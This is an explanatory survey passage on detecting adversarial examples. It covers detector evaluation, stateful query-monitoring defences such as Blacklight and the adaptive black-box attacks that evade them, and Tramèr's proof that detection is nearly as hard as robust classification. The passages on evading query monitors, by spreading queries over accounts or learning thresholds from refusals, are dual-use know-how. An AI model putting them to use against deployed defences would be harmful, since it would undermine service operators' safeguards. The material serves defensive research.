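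One warning sign is a gradient-free attack that does better than a gradient-based one. Another is an attack that keeps failing as the perturbation budget grows. With an L∞ budget of 0.5 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, an attacker can turn any MNIST digit into the same plain grey square. A classifier must give all these squares the same label, so its worst-case accuracy cannot be much above 10%. If accuracy stays much higher under an attack with this budget, the attack has missed inputs that fool the classifier.

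Finally, the tester must fix the false positive rate before counting the attacks caught. Carlini and Wagner ask designers to report at least the detection rate at 1% false positives, since a detector with 60% overall accuracy could be useful or useless. They also advise against testing on MNIST alone and ask designers to publish their code. They had to write their own versions of seven of the ten detectors.

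### The signature-guided verifier

*Learning to Verify* meets most of these requirements. It leaves the classifier unchanged and trains a second network, the verifier, to judge the classifier's answers. If the classifier gives image x the label ŷ, the score is:

A(x) = 1 − (the verifier's probability for ŷ)

For example, if the classifier labels an image "cat" and the verifier gives "cat" a probability of 0.2, the score is 0.8. The designers set a separate threshold for each label so that about 5% of the clean calibration images with that label score above it.

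The verifier starts as a copy of the classifier. It is then trained to give the original label on attacks designed to fool both networks. Another loss term keeps its predictions on clean images close to the classifier's.

The "signatures" come from a feature selection step. For each class, the method uses mutual information to choose up to 256 hidden activations that best separate genuine members of the class from attacks that imitate it. Training also optimizes the simulated attacks to make these activations look genuine. The finished detector does not use the signatures, so it needs only one pass through each network.

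The evaluation used 1,000 successful attacks per test and three training runs. The table shows how often the detector accepted an adversarial image.

| Attack on both networks | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projected gradient descent, L∞ | 57.2% | 56.9% | 51.3% |
| A variant with adaptive steps, L∞ | 57.5% | 56.8% | 51.2% |
| AutoAttack, then refined against the detector, L∞ | 57.1% | 56.0% | 51.3% |
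| Carlini–Wagner style, L2 | 95.6% | 94.5% | 37.6% |

Four simpler detectors accepted between 97% and 100% of adversarial images when projected gradient descent was used to attack each detector's own score. One of them, which used a version of the Mahalanobis distance, had a ROC-AUC of 0.0055 on CIFAR-10, so it almost always scored attacked images as more normal than clean ones.

The attack budgets may explain why the L2 results look inconsistent. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives an L2 change of about 1.7. The L2 attack could make changes of up to 3.0, well beyond anything in the verifier's training, and the same holds for SVHN. STL-10 images are larger, and at their original size of 96 × 96 pixels, an L∞ change of 8/255 can reach an L2 size of 5.2, so a limit of 3.0 is comparatively strict.

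The signatures did not improve detection. Without them, the share of CIFAR-10 attacks accepted under projected gradient descent fell from 57.2% to 51.1%. The signatures made the verifier more accurate on clean images, but the operator uses the classifier's labels instead. Training on adaptive attacks had a much larger effect, and removing it in a test on CIFAR-10 raised the share of attacks accepted from 53.8% to 99.8%.

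The verifier is therefore much like an adversarially trained classifier. Its accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images is 85.7%, and the detector stops about 43% of L∞ attacks. Yan and colleagues' network with ordinary adversarial training was 84.6% accurate on clean images and 44.7% under attack. The attacks differ, so the comparison is rough, but it provides no evidence that the detector resists attacks better than adversarial training alone. The detector's advantage is that the operator keeps the original classifier's 93% accuracy on clean images, though it rejects about one clean image in 20.

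Some doubts remain about the tests. The three L∞ attacks gave almost the same results, but they could share a weakness because all of them rely on the gradients of the same two networks. The designers also report each attack separately instead of counting the most successful one for each image. If one input in 1,000 were an attack, fewer than 1% of this detector's alarms would be correct.

### Attackers who know less

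In Carlini and Wagner's tests, attackers with limited knowledge did nearly as well as those with full knowledge, so detectors may be vulnerable even if, as is plausible, real attackers rarely know everything. Limited knowledge can even help an attacker by accident, since two of the detectors that Aldahdooh and colleagues tested missed nearly all attacks computed on a substitute network.

Some real attackers, like the phishers that NIST describes, crop and blur images instead of using optimisation. A detector may never face an adaptive attack from them, but its detection rate on projected gradient descent is weak evidence of how well it would detect cropped or blurred images.

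A more modest claim is that a detector makes attacks harder even if it can be beaten. For several of the detectors that Carlini and Wagner evaded, the attacker had to change the input by 0% to 34% more than without the detector. Dropout required a much larger increase, and reducing the colour levels more than quadrupled the change needed on CIFAR-10. These gains protect little if people still cannot see the change. For a black-box attacker, the number of queries is a more relevant measure of difficulty.

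### Detecting a series of queries

An attacker who can only query a model usually sends many versions of the same image, and a service can look for this pattern. Chen, Carlini and Wagner proposed such a detector in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019). A network converts each query into a short list of numbers, so that similar images get similar lists. The detector averages the distances from the new query to the k nearest earlier queries and raises an alarm if the average is too small. The researchers set the alarm threshold so that it would flag 0.1% of the training images if they arrived in random order.

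An attacker can spread queries over several accounts. *Blacklight* (2020) therefore compares each query with those from all accounts. It rounds the pixel values, turns segments of the image into short codes, and rejects a query that shares too many codes with an earlier one. The service can clear the stored codes once a day. An attacker who waited for each reset would need about three years to complete an attack, by the paper's estimate.

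Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023), in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, showed that each refusal reveals something about how similar two queries can be without being refused. An attacker can use this information to adapt without knowing the model or which detector protects it. They tested standard and adaptive versions of six attacks, and the table gives the range of success rates.

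| Detector | Data | Standard attacks | Adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blacklight | CIFAR-10 | 0% | 81–99% |
| Blacklight | ImageNet | 0% | 38–100% |
| PIHA | CIFAR-10 | 0–29% | 67–99% |
| PIHA | ImageNet | 0–28% | 46–100% |
| IIoT-SDA | malware | 0–91% | 30–100% |

PIHA also compares codes, but computes them from the image's colours and textures. IIoT-SDA is a detector for industrial devices. Standard attacks were enough to defeat Chen and colleagues' detector, which bans accounts. They succeeded on at least 98% of images and used between 2 and 21 accounts on average.

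One attack on CIFAR-10 needed about 1,500 queries against Blacklight, compared with 900 against an unprotected model. Feng and colleagues estimated that the added queries would cost an attacker only $1 to $18 on commercial services. A stricter similarity threshold raised Blacklight's false positive rate from 0.2% to 0.9%, but each of the six attacks still succeeded more than 63% of the time.

An attacker with a good substitute model may need only one query, which leaves no series of queries for a detector to find. One of the older attacks that Feng and colleagues ran for comparison got past Blacklight on a third of CIFAR-10 images after an average of two queries.

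Harmless queries can also resemble each other, as *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) points out in criticising detectors that compare queries one pair at a time. Frames from a security camera are one example. Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, therefore add a second check. Once their detector has found at least 15 similar queries, it examines the probability the model gave the first query's label for each of them. An attacker chooses each query based on earlier answers, so the probabilities may drift, for instance from 0.95 to 0.90, 0.84 and 0.77. Lee and colleagues expect the probabilities for harmless frames to vary without a pattern. The detector applies the Ljung–Box test, which checks whether the values in a sequence depend on earlier ones.

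One experiment used 100 attack sequences and 100 camera sequences, each with 50 queries. On both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the proposed detector flagged every attack and none of the camera sequences. Blacklight also flagged every attack, but it flagged at least 96 of the camera sequences too. This is a clear improvement for services that process video, at least against attackers who don't try to hide the drift.

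The evidence on attackers who know the detector is weaker. Lee and colleagues ran two of Feng and colleagues' adaptive attacks against the first stage of their detector, and neither succeeded within 50,000 queries. But in the same experiment, both attacks also failed every time against Blacklight on CIFAR-10, where Feng and colleagues had reported success rates of 82% and 98% with a few thousand queries. The settings may have differed, or Lee and colleagues may have used too weak a version of the attacks. They also used only 20 images per dataset, and an attack that works on one image in ten would fail on all 20 about 12% of the time.

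## Is detection easier in principle than correct classification?

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2022) proves that, if computing time does not matter, detection is easier than correct classification by only a factor of two in the perturbation budget. Detection looks like the easier task because a detector can stop an attack without working out the correct label.

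Tramèr treats the classifier and its detector as one system that either labels an input or rejects it. Here, "detector" means the whole system. It is robust on a clean image at distance ε if it labels that image correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every altered version within ε. A detector that rejects everything is not robust, because it never labels the clean image. A classifier that cannot reject inputs must label every altered version correctly to be robust. A detector's robust accuracy with detection is the share of clean images on which it is robust.

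### From a detector to a classifier

Suppose that a detector is robust at distance ε. Tramèr uses it to build a classifier that always gives a label. For an input x̂, the classifier works as follows:

1. Run the detector on x̂. If it accepts the input, return its label.
2. If it rejects the input, search all points within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the detector accepts, and return the label of that point.
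3. If there is no such point, return a random label.

Let x be a clean image on which the detector is robust, meaning that it accepts x and that every point it accepts within ε of x is labeled correctly. Let x̂ be an altered version within ε/2 of x. If the detector accepts x̂, the label of x̂ is correct. If the detector rejects x̂, the classifier searches for an accepted point within ε/2 of x̂. The search must succeed, because x is such a point. Any point it finds is within ε of x by the triangle inequality, so the classifier returns the correct label.

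Suppose a detector is robust at ε = 8/255, and one pixel in a photograph of a cat has a brightness of 100 out of 255. An attacker raises it to 104, and the detector rejects the result. The classifier then searches the values from 100 to 108 for one that the detector accepts. At 100, the detector outputs "cat". If the search finds 107 first, the output must also be "cat", because 107 is within 8 of the original. Under L∞, the same reasoning applies to all the pixels at once, so a detector robust at 8/255 gives a classifier robust at 4/255.

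Error-correcting codes work the same way. If a sender sends each bit three times, the valid messages are 000 and 111. A receiver can detect up to two errors, because it takes three to turn one valid message into the other. A receiver that corrects errors by choosing the nearest valid message can correct only one.

The search makes the classifier impractical. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and with a limit of 4/255 each can take up to nine levels, so the search may have to check more than 10^2,900 images. Gradient methods could search faster, but they may miss the accepted points.

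### From a classifier to a detector

The converse builds a detector from a classifier that is robust at ε/2. The detector labels x̂ with this classifier, then searches within ε/2 of x̂ for a point with a different label. If it finds one, it rejects x̂.

Suppose the classifier is robust on x at ε/2. It then labels every point within ε/2 of x correctly, so the detector accepts x and labels it correctly. Let x̂ be an altered version of x within ε of it. The point halfway between them is within ε/2 of x, so it has the correct label. It is also within ε/2 of x̂, so if the detector accepts x̂, the two must have the same label, and the label of x̂ is correct.

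Tramèr states the converse for any distance, but the proof needs a point halfway between two inputs, and under L0 such a point does not always exist. If a spammer changes three words, any email in between differs from the original or the final version by at least two words, more than half the total. This problem does not affect the first result, whose proof needs only the triangle inequality.

Unlike the first result, the converse can also reduce accuracy on clean images. The detector rejects clean images near the classifier's decision boundary, so this accuracy may be no higher than the classifier's accuracy under attack. Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti (2021), in *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining*, prove that in two-class problems any rule for abstaining trades off robustness against performance on unaltered inputs.

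*Playing it Safe* (Laidlaw, 2019) had already tested an adversarially trained classifier that abstains near its boundary. *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (Chen, Raghuram and colleagues, 2023) made a practical version by replacing the exhaustive search with ten steps of projected gradient descent, searching within about 1.4/255 of each CIFAR-10 image. At that distance, the detector rejected about 5% of the clean images that would have been labelled correctly. Under a set of adaptive attacks with a budget of 8/255, robust accuracy was 57.1% with the detector, compared with 50.0% for a method that used the same type of adversarial training but rejected low-confidence predictions.

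Chen and colleagues also object to treating every rejection of an altered image as a success. If a self-driving car rejects a slightly marked speed-limit sign, someone may have to take over the driving. One earlier detector had a robust accuracy with detection of 75.5% on MNIST at an L∞ budget of 0.4, but it rejected at least one change no larger than 0.02 for 99.3% of the images.

Suppose instead that the system must correctly label all inputs changed by up to αε and may reject only those changed by more. For two classes, their bound implies that a classifier robust at (1 + α)ε/2 is enough, and that for some data this result cannot be improved. With ε = 8/255, the classifier must be robust at 4/255 if α is 0, 6/255 if α is ½, and 8/255 if α is 1. Being able to reject inputs therefore helps less as the designer allows fewer rejections.

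### A check on published claims

Suppose one paper reports a detector with 90% robust accuracy at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, and another reports a classifier with 90% at 4/255. In 2022 the second claim would have drawn suspicion, because the best classifier trained without extra data reached about 79%. The first claim implies the second if we ignore computing time, even though it sounds more modest.

Tramèr doubts that unlimited computing would make robust classification much easier, because data seems to be what is lacking. Adversarially trained models can already label every attacked training image in CIFAR-10 correctly, but they fail on new images. The classifier in the proof also needs no more training data than the detector, and uses its extra computation only when labelling an input. This makes a breakthrough unlikely but does not rule one out.

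To apply the check, Tramèr estimated each detector's robust accuracy from its published error rates:

robust accuracy with detection ≥ 1 − (false positive rate + share of attacks missed + classifier's ordinary error rate)

For example, one CIFAR-10 detector flagged 20% of clean images and missed 19% of attacks with an L2 budget of 4, and its classifier had an error rate of 5%. The bound therefore implies a classifier with at least 56% accuracy at a budget of 2. The best classifier Tramèr knew of reached 10%.

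Twelve of 14 published detectors implied the existence of a classifier more robust than any known at the time. The table shows six of the 14, most of them built on methods described earlier.

| Detector | Data and budget | Implied accuracy at half the budget | Best classifier at half the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| LID | MNIST, L2 4.2 | 99% | 72% |
| Density and uncertainty | CIFAR-10, L2 2.7 | 43% | 36% |
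| NIC | CIFAR-10, L∞ 4/255 | 96% | 85% |
| Mahalanobis distance | CIFAR-10, L∞ 20/255 | 81% | 59% |
| Feature squeezing | ImageNet, L2 1.0 | 67% | 54% |
| Response to random noise | CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 66% | 79% |

Most of the detectors' designers had tested only fixed attacks, but Tramèr treats their results as if they held for the worst attack. His comparison therefore shows only that the published rates are not believable as worst-case rates, which is consistent with the later success of adaptive attacks against many of these detectors.

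Passing the check is weak evidence in a detector's favour. The last detector in the table passed, even though an adaptive attack had already reduced its detection rate to zero.

### The check in 2026

Classifiers have since improved, so a detector's claimed results must now be higher to arouse suspicion. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) analysed the models in RobustBench, a public ranking that tests classifiers with AutoAttack. The most robust CIFAR-10 model was 75.3% accurate under attack at 8/255 and 93.6% accurate on clean images. The models analysed date from 2024 or earlier.

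Classifier accuracy at 8/255 is directly comparable with the results of detectors tested at 16/255. The Mahalanobis result would still be a breakthrough, since it implies 81% accuracy at 10/255, where accuracy should be lower than at 8/255. The NIC result implies 96% accuracy at 2/255, while none of the 98 CIFAR-10 models in this category exceeds 95.2% even without an attack. A model trained specifically for such a small budget might do better.

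The hypothetical claim of 90% at 8/255 is harder to judge. It implies 90% accuracy at 4/255, a budget for which Bunzel gives no CIFAR-10 figure. The top model's accuracy at that budget must lie between 75.3% and 93.6%, so 90% may no longer be far above what the best classifiers achieve.

Human performance also limits how high a detector's robust accuracy can plausibly be. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) estimates from a small study that people label about 90% of attacked CIFAR-10 images correctly, because the rest no longer fit their original label. A detector with much more than 90% robust accuracy at 16/255 would therefore imply a classifier that outperforms people at the standard budget of 8/255.

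The converse implies that the top model, combined with an exhaustive search, would give a detector robust at 16/255 on 75.3% of images. But that detector would reject the 18.3% of clean images that the model labels correctly only when nobody attacks them, so nearly all its alarms would be false if attacks are rare.

### What the theorem leaves open

An efficient detector may exist even where no efficient robust classifier does. Other researchers have constructed artificial data on which learning a robust classifier is computationally hard. A good detector for such data would not contradict this hardness result, because the theorem's reduction turns the detector only into an inefficient classifier. Tramèr considers an efficient version of the reduction implausible, at least with this kind of search.

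The theorem also assumes that the detector has no wrongly accepted points within ε of the clean image. A weaker aim is to make such points too hard to find for any attacker with realistic computing power. The proof fails for a detector that meets only this weaker aim, because an exhaustive search could return one of those points.

Secret keys raise the same issue. *Provable Adversarial Detection* reports detection rates of 84–90% on CIFAR-10 and two sets of small greyscale images, against attackers who know the detector's design but not its secret key, a string of bits. The classifier in Tramèr's proof runs the detector with the key, so its search can find wrongly accepted inputs that the attacker cannot identify. These rates therefore do not imply a robust classifier, and they do not measure how well the detector works against an attacker who obtains the key.

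The proof needs a distance that satisfies the triangle inequality, and some attacks have no suitable one. An attacker who puts a sticker on an object changes one patch of the image, and researchers usually measure the attack by the size of the patch. If one change covers a small square in the top left corner and another covers one in the bottom right, no patch of twice the area contains both. The triangle inequality therefore fails, and the proof does not apply. If there is no limit on the change, the definition of robustness stops making sense, because every photograph of a dog would count as an altered photograph of a cat.

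### Detection and mitigation

Gluch and Goldwasser (2025), in *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, remove the distance limit and restrict the attacker's computing time instead. The defender trains a model f and may keep some information private. The attacker studies f and sends a batch of inputs, which can be anything. The defender then responds in one of two ways:

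- In defence by detection, the defender either flags the batch or lets f's answers stand.
- In defence by mitigation, the defender may also replace f's answers with better ones.

Either defence must rarely flag ordinary batches, and any answers it lets through must be almost all correct.

For classification, they prove that a defence by detection exists exactly when a defence by mitigation does. To turn mitigation into detection, the defender computes the replacement answers and flags the batch if too many differ from those of the classifier f. Suppose the permitted error is 1%. On an ordinary batch, f and the replacements will each almost always be wrong on at most 2% of inputs, so they disagree on at most 4%. If an attack makes f wrong on more than 7% of inputs while the replacements are wrong on at most 3%, the two disagree on more than 4%, and the defender flags the batch.

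The opposite direction is easy. Mitigation also allows flagging, so the defender keeps f's outputs and the detector's flags. This conclusion is weaker than Tramèr's, whose classifier has to label every input, but the conversion is efficient and covers attackers with limited computing power.

The argument from disagreement fails for generation, where one input can have many valid outputs. Two good translations of a sentence may differ in most of their words, so a difference between them is not evidence that either is wrong.

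Gluch and Goldwasser construct a generation task for which mitigation is possible but detection is not. Each input has a difficulty level k, and a valid answer is another input, of level at least k + √k, rounded down. A model trained on K samples can answer inputs only up to roughly level K. The attacker starts with an easy input and feeds each answer back to the model until the model fails. If the limit is level 10,000, this takes about 200 rounds.

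Half of all ordinary inputs are encrypted, which hides how hard they are. The attacker encrypts a hard input, so the defender cannot tell it from an ordinary one. But a defender who mitigates can collect about √K new samples, slightly improve the model and answer correctly without knowing whether there was an attack. Detection remains impossible even with far more data. A later version of the paper proves a similar result in which the defender needs extra computing time instead of new samples.

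The proofs rest on cryptographic assumptions and use a task constructed solely for them. Gluch and Goldwasser relate the result to language models, where an attacker's prompt may be impossible to distinguish from an ordinary one. The result shows that giving a safe answer can be easier than recognising such a prompt, but nobody has shown that real prompts have the task's structure.

### Certified classifiers that abstain

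A certified classifier can prove that its label is the same for every point within a given distance of an input. This proof replaces the exhaustive search, which gives an efficient form of the converse. The system certifies each input at ε/2 and abstains if it cannot. If it certifies both a clean image and an altered version within ε, the midpoint between them lies in both certified regions, so the labels agree.

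A certificate may fail even when every nearby point has the same label. The system then rejects an input that an exhaustive search would have accepted.

Certified results closely match the factor of two. Tramèr compares a classifier that has 39% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 4/255 with a 2021 detector by Sheikholeslami and colleagues that has 37% at 8/255. Doubling both budgets gives 33% and 32%, respectively. These figures are proven, so no stronger attack can lower them, but they are far below the accuracies that uncertified classifiers reach in tests.

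Randomised smoothing is a common way to produce certificates for L2 changes. The system adds random noise to many copies of an input and returns the label that the underlying classifier gives most often. If the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and the most common label has a probability of at least p, above one half, the certified distance is:

R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, R is 0.64. The system estimates p from a sample and uses a lower confidence limit. If 55 of 100 copies get the label "cat", the 95% lower limit is about 0.46, so the system abstains. If 5,500 of 10,000 get that label, the limit is about 0.54, and the system can certify a distance of about 0.05.

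Abstention here means only that the evidence for any one label is too weak, which can also happen with a clean image. If R is at least ε, then at the stated confidence an attack within the budget cannot have changed the smoothed label. The label may still be wrong if the classifier was wrong on the original image.

Abstention can also distort an evaluation, as *Robust Privacy* (2026) explains. The paper uses smoothed classifiers to limit what an attacker can infer from a model's answers. When measuring certified distances, the researchers counted every uncertified input as an abstention, because leaving these inputs out would overstate the guarantee. When testing attacks that try to extract private information or copy the model, they made the classifier always return a label. Otherwise an attack could have failed only because the model abstained, which happens more often on difficult tasks.
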